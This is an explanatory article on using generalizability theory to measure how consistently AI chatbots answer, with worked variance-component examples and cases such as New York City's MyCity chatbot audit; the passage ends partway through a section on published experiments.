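# Measuring the reliability of AI answers with generalizability theory

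## What reliability means and why AI answers vary

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much a measurement depends on the conditions under which it was taken. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 for psychological and educational tests. A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the topic and the teacher who marked it, and the method estimates how much each contributes. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because the models' answers also change with conditions that should make no difference.

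The chatbot on New York City's MyCity website gave different answers to the same question when the wording changed slightly. The city launched the chatbot in September 2023 for business owners and expanded it in March 2025 to cover city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing informative, then changed the ending to "5 year old kid" and got a detailed answer. They also got a different result when they wrote "nyc" instead of "NYC".

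The auditors also asked twice, in identical words, whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, and got a stock refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. One try of each summer-camp wording therefore cannot show whether word order mattered or whether a second try would have worked anyway, and the audit mentions no repeats. City officials attributed the inconsistency to the nature of generative AI, but the auditors pointed out that the officials also kept changing the data behind the chatbot. There are thus at least three possible causes (wording, chance and a changing system), and tests of this kind cannot separate them. The city took the chatbot down by early February 2026, after a new mayor had called it "functionally unusable", as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports.

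### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model takes in all the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A standard function turns these scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token, usually by a random draw that favors more probable tokens. The chosen token joins the context, and the process repeats.

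Their running example is a customer-support agent with a refund request in front of it and, to keep things simple, only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. The probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
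| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. At temperature 1, more than a third of the answers to identical requests would begin with something other than looking up the order, and about one in fifty would begin with a denial. Since each token becomes part of the context for the next, one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

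Each repeated call with identical input is a run. The randomness in a run comes from a routine that expands a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. With the same seed, model, context and software, the stream repeats and so does the answer. On a commercial service, however, answers often vary even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero (which usually makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time), though many people expect either setting to make an assistant repeatable. The servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This changes the scores very slightly, so when two tokens nearly tie, a different one can score highest. In an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified shifting batch sizes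 as the main reason such services vary even without sampling.

A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, and a paraphrase is another wording of it with the same meaning. An organization usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on tone, scope and what to refuse, and often adds passages from its own web pages. All of this text goes into the context. Changing a word there changes the probabilities the model computes from the first token of its answer on, so no seed or temperature setting cancels the effect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that prompt format changes responses even at temperature zero. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using AI models to grade language learners, likewise warns that a low temperature improves agreement between runs but does not reduce differences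 between prompts or models.

Answers also vary with the model version, meaning the particular release in use. Providers replace versions, sometimes without notice, and users can mistake the effect of an update for random variation. In 2024, a tenant attorney asked the New York chatbot whether tenants may withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and got a firm no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice, word for word. Both replies differed drastically from the one the attorney got, and one included a disclaimer about not being a lawyer that the reporters had never seen before. They suspected that someone was changing the system, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), but had no way to check.

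Some variation is harmless, such as a change in wording that leaves the outcome the same. A writer for the British consumer organization Which? asked the UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot refused each time, though its message on the third attempt differed from the earlier ones. It also refused when the question was reworded. Hydari and Iqbal likewise distinguish differences in surface form from differences in what the system does. Anyone who measures reliability has to decide beforehand which kind of difference to count.

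### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Reliability is how far an answer stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Accuracy is whether the answer is right. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. Any one of the three can be poor while the other two are good.

The answers to the restaurant question were unreliable. The auditors complained that the owner might or might not get the detailed answer, not that it was false.

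An AI's answers can be consistent but wrong. Ten members of The Markup's staff each asked the New York chatbot whether buildings must accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and all ten were told no, according to *Businesses are being told to break the law*, HackerNoon's reprint of The Markup's first investigation. The law requires buildings to accept them, with rare exceptions. Ten matching answers look perfectly reliable, in the same sense that a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is reliable, an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter. Yet one of The Markup's reporters had at some point received the correct answer, and so did Quartz when it tried the question. The answers agreed across the ten colleagues but not across a slightly wider set of askers, so the chatbot's reliability depended on which set was considered.

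The city's own accuracy figure for the chatbot was steady but not valid, because it didn't measure how often people got a correct answer. Officials said that the chatbot was over 95 percent accurate, week after week. Even if every count behind that figure was right, they had divided by the prompts they had recorded instead of the questions people had asked, and they had left out answers that they themselves had marked as having room for improvement. The New York City Comptroller calculated that dividing by questions asked would have given between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025.

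A sound score can also mislead when people apply it to something narrower than it covers. In the UK government's tests, GOV.UK Chat was 90 percent accurate across all topics. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity initiative, tested it on tax questions alone and found signs of lower accuracy, though the sample was much smaller (LITRG, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). One of the wrong answers was that giving a house to a sister would never lead to capital gains tax. The 90 percent figure may be fair for the service as a whole but too high for tax questions.

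Generalizability theory measures only reliability. Several AI models may agree because their training data overlaps and they share the same flaws. Kishore stresses this danger, and no analysis of agreement will reveal it.

### From one error term to several

The older way of thinking about reliability, classical test theory, goes back to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. It rests on one equation:

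**X = T + E**

X is the score a person gets. T is the true score, the person's average over infinitely many independent sittings. E is error, the difference between X and T. A test is reliable to the extent that differences in X between people come from differences in T.

The error term E combines all sources of error, including a bad night's sleep, an unlucky question and a harsh marker. Testers have several standard ways to estimate reliability, and each counts different sources as error. The National Council on Measurement in Education's training module *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* compares them. If testers give the same test on two days, day-to-day changes count as error, but the choice of questions does not, because the questions are the same both times. If they check how well the questions within a single sitting agree, the choice of questions counts and day-to-day changes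 do not. If they give two different forms on two days, both count. The last method almost always yields the lowest figure and the single sitting the highest. None of the three is a miscalculation. They differ because they count different sources of error, which the equation does not separate.

AI evaluation has the same problem. Sending the same prompt to a model fifty times and reporting the agreement is like giving one test on several days. The agreement may be excellent, but it doesn't show how much the answers would vary if the prompt were worded differently. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of AI grading in a Chinese language exam, favors generalizability theory over classical test theory because the older theory combines all sources of error into a single term.

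Cronbach had contributed to the older approach himself. In 1951 he published coefficient alpha, still a very common statistic for agreement within a single sitting. His 1963 article with Rajaratnam and Gleser, "Theory of Generalizability: A Liberalization of Reliability Theory", started from the idea that testers want to generalize from one teacher's reading of one essay to other essays and other teachers. To do that, they have to state which other essays and teachers they mean. Analysis of variance, a standard technique for splitting variation by source, can then divide the error into parts. Harinder Nanda joined the three to write the full treatment, the 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In the theory, alpha is the special case in which the questions are the only source of error.

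Generalizability theory also requires only that test forms could have come from the same pool, whereas classical theory requires strictly parallel forms, which are interchangeable in every respect that matters and very hard to write. The weaker requirement suits AI testing because nobody can guarantee that two paraphrases will affect a model equally.

### The vocabulary, by way of an essay exam

In the NCME module's example, 100 students take a writing exam with four essay tasks and two raters. The students are the objects of measurement, because the exam is meant to distinguish between them. Tasks and raters are facets, which are conditions that vary between measurements. The universe of admissible observations consists of all the tasks and raters that the examiners would accept as equally good. A student's universe score is their average over that universe. It replaces the true score, but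 it changes if the examiners redefine the universe.

If every student writes on every task and both raters mark every essay, the design is crossed. The analyst can then see whether one rater is harsher throughout, or whether some students do well on one task and badly on another. If each task has its own pair of raters, the raters are nested within tasks. A low average on one task could then mean a hard task or harsh raters, and the analyst cannot tell which from the data. Examiners often accept nesting because it saves marking time, though a crossed design is generally better for finding where error comes from.

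A facet is random if its levels stand in for a larger set, as when next year's exam will use new tasks of the same kind. It is fixed if those levels are the only ones of interest. If the examiners plan to use the same four tasks forever, a student's knack for those tasks counts as part of what the exam measures, not as error.

### The same terms applied to AI answers

| Term | Essay exam | AI assistant |
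|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Student | Policy issue, graded response or AI system |
| Facets | Task, rater | Wording, run, model version, judge |
| Universe of admissible observations | All acceptable tasks and raters | All acceptable wordings, runs, versions and judges |
| Crossed | Every student does every task | Every issue comes up in every wording on every version |
| Nested | Separate raters for each task | Separate runs for each combination of wording and version |
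| Fixed facet | The same tasks every year | One system prompt that the organization keeps |

The theory works on numbers, so a person or AI model, called the judge, must first give each answer a score. The score could be 1 if the answer says that landlords must accept vouchers and 0 if it says they need not, or it could be a mark from 0 to 5 for quality. Judges also vary in the scores they give.

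For an organization, the natural object of measurement is the policy issue. Answers about refunds and trash should differ because the policies do, but answers about the same policy should not. Other purposes call for other objects. In Kishore's tutorial, the objects are learners' written requests, which AI models grade. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes the AI system as the object because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is meant to tell systems apart. Earlier applications took the test item as the object and so, according to the paper, measured the quality of the annotation rather than the worth of the benchmark. They treated differences between systems as unwanted variation, whereas the 2026 paper treats them as signal.

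Drawing the boundary of the universe takes more judgment than any other step. Kishore treats a paraphrase that changes what is being measured as a different instrument, and recommends that two experts confirm that wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. For example, when LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter heating payment, the answer began with an unqualified no. That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income. A tester who pooled questions saying "my pension is £33,000" with similar-sounding ones saying "my income is £33,000" would therefore record a legitimate difference between answers as error. Near-identical paraphrases cause the opposite problem by hiding variation that real customers would encounter.

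Runs are nested within wordings because the third run of one wording has nothing in common with the third run of another, whereas a rater is the same person from essay to essay. Each wording also needs more than one run. When a design includes only one condition of a facet, that facet's effect merges with others and no later calculation can separate them, which the measurement specialist Robert Brennan calls "the problem of one." The auditors in the summer-camp test appear to have tried each wording once, which would give the test this weakness.

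Whether to treat the model version as a fixed facet depends on what an organization wants to claim. If it has tested one version and makes claims only about that version, the facet is fixed. If the provider may change the version and the organization wants its claim to still hold afterward, the facet is random, and the tested versions are a sample, probably a small one, from a larger set. Customers' wording is nearly always random because an organization can't choose how customers phrase their questions.

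An organization that offers an assistant to the public therefore needs to know how much each source contributes to the variation in the answers, because the remedies differ and money spent on more runs will not fix a sensitivity to wording. It must also decide how much variation to accept in statements the public will attribute to it, weighing how much a wrong or changed answer would harm the person who relied on it.

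## How generalizability theory divides the variation in answers

Suppose an organization runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about forty policy issues, such as refunds, deliveries and warranties. Testers ask about every issue in several wording styles, such as a formal question, a chatty message and a string of keywords. They put every question to several versions of the model and repeat each combination a few times. One judge then scores the stance of every answer from 0 (a firm no) to 10 (a firm yes), so "yes, but only if the box is unopened" might get a 6. Because there is only one judge, the judge's habits are counted as part of the assistant's stance.

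In a generalizability study, or G study, testers collect such scores and estimate how much variance comes from each source. They can then use the results in a decision study, or D study, to predict how reliable a different testing plan would be. The assistant and the numbers in this section are an invented example.

### The model for a single score

The theory writes each score as a sum:

**X = μ + i + w + v + iw + iv + wv + iwv + r**

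Here μ is the average over all issues, wordings and versions. The issue effect i is the assistant's average stance on an issue minus μ. The effects w and v are the shifts that a wording style and a version each cause on all issues alike. Terms with two letters are interactions. For example, iw is the extra shift from combining a particular issue and wording style, beyond their separate effects. The three-way term iwv is the shift specific to one combination of issue, wording and version, and r is the difference between one run and the average of many runs of the same combination.

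The third column of the table breaks down one answer about refunds, where μ is 5. The last column gives the variance of each effect across the whole study, called its variance component.

| Source | What it captures | Effect on the refund answer | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Different policies get different stances | +2.0 | 4.00 |
| Wording | A style moves all issues together | +0.3 | 0.05 |
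| Version | A version moves all issues together | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| Issue × wording | A style moves some issues and not others | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Issue × version | A version moves some issues and not others | +0.9 | 0.80 |
| Wording × version | A style works differently on one version | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Issue × wording × version | Peculiar to one combination | −0.3 | 0.23 |
| Run | Repeated calls differ | −0.4 | 0.40 |

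The effects add up to +1.0, so the judge scored this answer 6. The universe score for refunds, the average over all acceptable wordings, versions and runs, is 5 + 2 = 7.

The components also add up, to a total variance of 6.20, because the effects are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated mostly because the model defines each one as a deviation from an average and treats the issues, wordings and versions as random draws. Brennan (2003) points out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that the model does not require the scores to follow a bell curve.

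The square root of a variance is easier to picture because it is in points rather than squared points. Stances on different issues typically lie about 2 points from the overall average. A new version shifts the average over all issues by only about 0.3 points, but shifts individual issues by a further 0.9 points, some up and some down. Comparing two versions by their average stance would therefore show almost no change, even though customers who asked about particular policies could get noticeably different answers.

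### Absolute and relative error

Absolute error is the difference between the observed score and the universe score. For the refund answer it is 6 − 7 = −1, the sum of every effect except the issue effect. It matters whenever someone, such as a customer, relies on the answer's content.

Relative error matters when we only need to compare issues with each other. Suppose a manager wants to know which policies the assistant presents most generously, and asks about all of them in the same style and on the same version. The effects w, v and wv shift every issue equally, so they do not change the order and are left out of the relative error. For the refund answer, the relative error is −1.0 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.8.

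The corresponding variances for one answer are:

- relative error variance, σ²(δ) = 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.23 + 0.40 = 2.03
- absolute error variance, σ²(Δ) = 2.03 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 2.20

Each has its own coefficient, which divides the signal by the signal plus the error. With σ²(i) for the issue variance:

**Eρ² = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(δ)] = 4.00 / 6.03 = 0.66**

**Φ = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(Δ)] = 4.00 / 6.20 = 0.65**

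Eρ² is the generalizability coefficient and Φ is the dependability coefficient. Φ can never be higher than Eρ², because Φ is calculated with absolute error, which includes all of the relative error used in Eρ². The two are close here because the shifts common to all issues are small.

The symbol Eρ² stands for the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. Brennan notes that it is also approximately the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the same kind. If two people each asked the assistant about all forty issues once, each in their own style and on their own version, their two lists of scores would correlate at about 0.66.

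The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance, √2.20 = 1.48 points. It describes how far a single answer typically falls from the assistant's average stance on that issue. If two customers ask about the same policy under different conditions, the typical gap between their answers is larger, √2 × 1.48, or about 2.1 points, because both answers contain error. Answers below 5 on the scale lean toward no and answers above 5 lean toward yes, so a gap of that size could change what a customer does.

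### Why repeated runs suggest 0.93

If the testers had used only one wording and one version, with several runs per issue, they would have found a reliability of 0.93 for the same assistant.

This is Brennan's "problem of one" in numbers. Whatever is peculiar to refunds under that wording and that version is present in every refund score, so the analysis counts it as signal:

**(4.00 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.23) / (4.00 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.23 + 0.40) = 5.63 / 6.03 = 0.93**

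The denominator is still 6.03, but the numerator now includes 1.63 of variance that was previously counted as error. The 0.93 is correct, but it measures only how well one run predicts another run of the identical prompt on the same version.

Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, works through this problem for essay exams that have a single topic. He also discusses why the problem remains even if the study is repeated with other topics and reliability is high every time. Each repetition has only one topic, so its reliability is inflated in the same way, and so is the average. An additional study in which the same people write on at least two topics does help, even if it is small.

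Kishore shows the same thing with simulated data on AI grading. He compared five repeated runs of each of twelve combinations of prompt and model, and agreement within each combination was excellent, between .91 and .94. But Eρ² for a single rating was .74 once he counted prompts and models as sources of error, a problem that checking each combination separately would not have revealed.

### Planning a better measurement

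A D study asks what would happen if the testers averaged several answers per issue. Let W be the number of wordings, V the number of versions and R the number of runs of each combination. The mean of several uncorrelated values has the variance of one value divided by how many there are, so each component shrinks by the number of separate conditions that enter the average:

**σ²(δ) = σ²(iw)/W + σ²(iv)/V + σ²(iwv)/(W×V) + σ²(r)/(W×V×R)**

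**σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/W + σ²(v)/V + σ²(wv)/(W×V)**

The issue variance doesn't shrink, because it is what the testers are trying to measure. The results for the invented assistant are:

| Wordings | Versions | Runs of each combination | Answers per issue | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
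| 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Five runs of one prompt reduce only the run component, from 0.40 to 0.08. Relative error falls from 2.03 to 1.71 and Eρ² rises to 0.70. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise Eρ² only to 0.71, because more runs don't reduce the interactions with wording and version.

Five wordings with one run each use the same five calls but reduce error more. They cut the issue × wording component from 0.60 to 0.12 and the three-way component from 0.23 to about 0.05. The run component also falls to 0.08, because each wording gets its own run. Relative error is now 1.05 and Eρ² is 0.79. Extra runs beyond that add almost nothing, with 25 answers on one version giving an Eρ² of 0.80. The issue × version variance remains at 0.80, and it alone would keep Eρ² below 0.84 however many wordings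 the testers tried.

It takes five wordings on each of five versions to reach the 0.93 that repeated runs had suggested. The pattern is similar in Kishore's simulated data, where five runs raised Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls, using two prompts on each of two models, raised it to 0.88.

Gains are also harder to make near the top of the scale. For a simple test in which questions are the only facet, Brennan calculates that going from .50 to .55 takes 22 percent more questions, but going from .90 to .95 takes 111 percent more. He therefore prefers the ratio of signal variance to error variance, which always doubles when the error variance is halved. For one answer from the invented assistant, the ratio is about 2 to 1 with relative error.

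Averaging answers helps testers estimate the assistant's typical stance more precisely, but it doesn't make the assistant more consistent. A customer who asks once still gets one answer, with a standard error of 1.48, however many prompts the organization tested. The standard errors for averages would apply to customers only if the assistant answered several rewordings of the question behind the scenes and gave the customer the average position.

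### Fixing the version

So far the version has been a random facet. If the organization treats it as fixed, the Eρ² for one answer rises from 0.66 to 0.80:

**(4.00 + 0.80) / (4.80 + 0.60 + 0.23 + 0.40) = 4.80 / 6.03 = 0.80**

The issue × version component now counts as signal instead of error, because the testers want to know the current version's stance on refunds, including anything specific to that version.

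The version components also drop out of absolute error, so Φ becomes 0.79 and the standard error falls to 1.14 points. With five wordings on the fixed version, Eρ² reaches 0.95 and the standard error falls to 0.51 points.

The figure is higher because the organization has made a smaller claim, and the assistant is no more consistent than before. Quoting the higher figure a month later for an updated assistant would be misleading, because 0.66 is the relevant figure in that case. Huebner, Skar and Huang describe a similar choice in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, where children's texts are marked on eight rating scales. Those scales may cover everything that matters in first-language writing lessons, but they may be only a sample of the possible scales if the claim is about writing in general.

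Fixing the wording as well might be reasonable where customers press a button that sends a standard question.

### What the scores are supposed to tell apart

The issue is the object of measurement in all of these coefficients, so they measure whether the assistant holds recognizably different positions on different policies, whoever asks. With a different object of measurement, the same kind of data can be evidence about something else.

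When the versions are the object of measurement, the version component of 0.10 becomes the signal, since the aim is now to tell which versions are generally more permissive. The issue component drops out of relative error because every version is tested on the same issues, while issue × version becomes noise. With one answer per version, Eρ² is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80 + 0.02 + 0.23 + 0.40), or 0.06. A single answer is therefore nearly useless for ranking versions, although the same components make it moderately informative about a policy. Averaging over all forty issues, in one style with one run per issue, raises Eρ² to 0.64.

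Published guides to AI evaluation also differ in their object of measurement. Kishore uses the graded response, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the AI model. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to a package for the statistics language R, uses the task and treats differences between models as error. A reported reliability for an AI evaluation is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states the object of measurement.

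This choice also means that an assistant with steadier answers can have a lower coefficient. Suppose a second assistant gives nearly every policy a cautious 8. Its issue variance is only 0.02, and its relative and absolute error variances are also 0.02. Eρ² is then 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.50, lower than the first assistant's 0.66, even though its standard error is 0.14 points, about a tenth of the first assistant's 1.48. If it answered exactly 8 every time, the formula would divide zero by zero. A Python module, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), returns a coefficient of 0 in that case.

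The low coefficient is correct, because Eρ² measures how well the scores separate the issues, and scores that are all alike can't separate them. But it is the wrong number for judging whether an answer will change. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that reliability coefficients depend on the group that takes the test, while the standard error is relatively insensitive to the group. For an assistant, the group is the list of issues. If the testers had picked policies with more extreme answers, so that the issue variance was 16 instead of 4, the same error would have given an Eρ² of 0.89. A list of very similar policies, with an issue variance of 1, would have given 0.33.

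An organization that cares about consistency should therefore report the standard error first, with the coefficients beside it. But the standard error is an average, and Lee and Harris stress that error usually differs across people and score levels. They recommend more attention to conditional standard errors, which give the error at each level or for each person. The invented assistant's 1.48 could describe either of two problems that need very different repairs. Answers could be about equally inconsistent on all issues, or nine issues in ten could have a standard error of about 0.45 while the tenth has one of about 4.5, with answers swinging between yes and no.

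### Styles and individual paraphrases

The example crosses wording styles with issues, because a style such as "string of keywords" works for any policy. Paraphrases are nested within issues, because each sentence fits only one issue. For example, "can i bring back a kettle" is only a way of asking about refunds.

If each issue has its own unrelated paraphrases, the analyst cannot tell whether the third refund paraphrase drew a generous answer because that way of writing always does, or because it does so only for refunds. The paraphrase variance and the issue-by-paraphrase variance merge into one component, σ²(p:i) = σ²(p) + σ²(ip), where p is paraphrase, i is issue, and the colon means "nested within". In the example, this component is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 if paraphrases vary as much as styles do.

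The NCME module shows that absolute error is the same in both designs, since it includes both components either way. Relative error is larger under nesting, because a shift due to wording no longer affects every issue equally and so doesn't cancel out. For the invented assistant, relative error rises from 2.03 to 2.10, which barely changes Eρ². The increase would be large if one style made the assistant much more permissive about everything.

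Even with crossed styles, if the testers write only one chatty sentence about refunds, the 0.60 for issue × wording mixes the effect of chattiness on refunds with the effect of that particular sentence. Writing two or more sentences for each pairing of style and issue would separate the two effects. The organization can systematically test and correct a problem with chattiness, but it has no list of styles to work through if any small change of phrasing has an effect.

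### Estimating the components

The oldest method compares averages. Suppose testers ask about three issues in two wordings, once each:

| Issue | Formal | Chatty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Warranties | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliveries | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first step is to calculate the variation that the row and column averages don't predict. The averages predict 8 for both refund answers, which are off by +1 and −1. The delivery answers are off by −1 and +1. The squares of these deviations add up to 4. Dividing 4 by the degrees of freedom, (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2, gives a leftover variance of 2.

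The issue averages 8, 5 and 2 have a variance of 9. Some of that is noise, because each average comes from only two answers. The noise equals the leftover variance of 2 divided by the two answers, or 1, so the issue component is 9 − 1 = 8. The standard formulas give the same result using mean squares, which are these variances multiplied by the number of answers in each average.

The two wording averages are identical, so their variance is 0. Subtracting 2/3, their share of the leftover variance, gives an estimated wording component of −0.67. A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance in a small sample, as it does here. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero.

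Mean squares are simple to use when every combination of conditions has the same number of answers. Real tests have gaps, for instance when the assistant times out or returns text that the judge cannot score. The tutorial *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* describes a method for such data that the statistician Charles Henderson published in 1953. It estimates the variance components from sums of squares weighted by the number of answers in each combination.

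Most analysts now use restricted maximum likelihood instead. A program searches for the set of variances that would make the observed scores most probable, with an allowance for having estimated the overall average from the same data. It tolerates gaps, and in common software it keeps the variances from going below zero. In R's lme4 package, the model for the invented study takes one line:

`score ~ 1 + (1|issue) + (1|wording) + (1|version) + (1|issue:wording) + (1|issue:version) + (1|wording:version) + (1|issue:wording:version)`

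Runs don't need a separate term because the variation between them is the residual. Kishore got the same variance components to three decimals from this method as from mean squares. Randomly deleting 3 percent of the ratings changed no component by more than .001.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each variance component and uses the data to narrow it. The result is a distribution for each component rather than a single estimate. This is useful when there are few versions, because the analyst can rule out impossible values from the start, such as a variance above 25 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when the data provide little information, the starting assumptions largely determine the result.

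Ready-made software saves work but assumes a particular study design. The AIMS Foundations module handles one facet plus repeated trials, so it cannot separate the effects of wording and version. It stops with an error if any combination has no data. The aiEvalR guide accepts several facets, but its example assumes that run 1 has a common effect on every task. That makes sense if a run is a session in which the whole test was given on one day, but not if the runs are independent calls.

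### One run per combination

With one run of each combination, no method can separate the three-way interaction from run noise. If the chatty refund question scores lower than expected on one version, that version may always score lower on that question, or the low score may be chance variation in that run. The analysis therefore gives the two sources as a single component of 0.23 + 0.40 = 0.63. In a study with only one facet, as in the small table of refunds, warranties and deliveries, the run noise merges with the issue × wording interaction.

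How much this matters depends on what the testers want to predict. If they want to predict Eρ² for five runs of one prompt, it would rise to 0.72 if the 0.63 were all noise, but stay at 0.66 if it were all interaction. They cannot tell from the data where in that range it would fall. But using five wordings with one run each divides both the noise and the interaction by five, so the predicted Eρ² is 0.79 however the 0.63 is split. One run per combination is therefore enough for testers who never intend to repeat a prompt. Testers who want to know whether the model's randomness causes inconsistent answers need at least two.

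### Why a few versions say so little

A G study of forty issues on three versions contains thousands of answers, but its estimate of the version component is based on only three averages, however precisely the testers have measured each one.

It is easy to underestimate how uncertain a variance estimate is when it comes from only a few models or prompts. For a variance computed from three draws from a bell curve, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. The upper end falls to about 14 times the estimate with four draws and a little over 3 times with ten. Kishore's simulated study estimated the variance component for models at 0.077 from three models, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. It estimated the component for prompts at 0.053 from four prompts, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. He suggests using six to ten carefully checked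 paraphrases, which are easy to write, and accepts that there will still be few usable models.

By a rough calculation for the invented assistant, with three versions, the version component of 0.10 could be anywhere from 0.03 to almost 4. At the upper end, Φ for one answer would be about 0.40 instead of 0.65. Eρ² is less uncertain because it leaves out shifts common to all issues, and the interactions it does include are estimated from many pairings. In Kishore's data, 120 responses rated by three models gave an interaction of 0.154, with an interval of only 0.126 to 0.191. The narrower interval, however, assumes that each issue reacts independently to a new version. If one update changes twenty policies at once for the same reason, the pairings provide less information than their number suggests.

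### Yes-or-no and graded answers

Sometimes the judge records only whether the assistant says yes (1) or no (0). If the assistant says yes with probability P, the variance from one run to the next is P × (1 − P). It is 0.25 when the assistant says yes half the time, 0.09 when it does so nine times in ten, and zero when it always gives the same answer. This variance therefore differs from issue to issue, and the run component is its average over all issues.

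The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes two scales for such data. On the probability scale, the analyst splits up the variance of the ones and zeros. On the log-odds scale, where P becomes the logarithm of P / (1 − P), effects add more naturally near the extremes. An increase of 1 on this scale raises an assistant's probability of answering yes from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 95 to 98 percent if it starts at 95. Log-odds coefficients that leave out the final random draw between yes and no are higher, and they suit research on what drives the assistant's leanings. The answers customers receive include that draw, so claims about them should use the probability scale.

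Calculating with scores from 0 to 10 assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. According to the Stanford chapter, this is usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. The alternative is a threshold model, which assumes an underlying leaning and estimates the cut points where one score changes to the next. If a judge rarely gives a 10, the model estimates a high last cut point for that judge, so this habit no longer distorts the assistant's estimated stance. Kishore recommends comparing the two approaches when many scores are at either end of the scale.

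Averages of stances can also be misleading. An assistant that gives half its customers a firm yes and the other half a firm no has a universe score of 5, the same as an assistant that tells everybody "it depends". Only the error variance shows the difference, and the first assistant never takes the position that its universe score describes.

### Errors that look like signal

If an assistant is consistently wrong about refunds, the wrong stance is its universe score for refunds. Such errors may even raise the coefficients. If the correct scores for most policies are near 5 and the assistant firmly denies a few rights that customers have, those false zeros increase the spread between issues, and the issue variance counts as signal. Lee and Harris make the general point that bias, if it enters a reliability coefficient, belongs with true-score variance and so increases reliability. A bias that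 affects all issues equally, such as making every policy sound one point more generous, shifts the overall average μ but doesn't change any variance component.

Kishore deliberately built such a flaw into his simulation. The AI graders rewarded longer texts more than the human raters did, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Neither the variance components nor the usual checks of agreement with human raters revealed this, and only a direct test for length did. The equivalent test for a policy assistant is to compare its answers with the written policy, issue by issue.

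The formulas also assume that the tested conditions are a random sample from the universe. Brennan concedes that this is "seldom if ever literally true" but finds it a useful idealization. Testers can get closer to a random sample of wordings by drawing on real customers' messages. Versions are harder to sample, because a provider does not pick its next release at random from the earlier ones. If the three versions in a study were all minor updates of one model, the issue × version component of 0.80 does not show how much the answers would change if the organization switched to a different model.

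## Experiments that vary wording, model and repeated runs

In the invented assistant, wording contributed somewhat more variance than chance differences between runs did. Researchers who have measured real models estimate wording's share of the variance at anywhere from 4 percent to about half. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team asked, how it scored the answers and which rewordings it allowed.

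### One creative task and 12,000 answers

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) crossed 12 models with 10 prompts and ran every combination 100 times. All the prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle, a standard test of creativity. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each answer. They also counted the ideas in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency.

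| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Runs | 11% | 34% |

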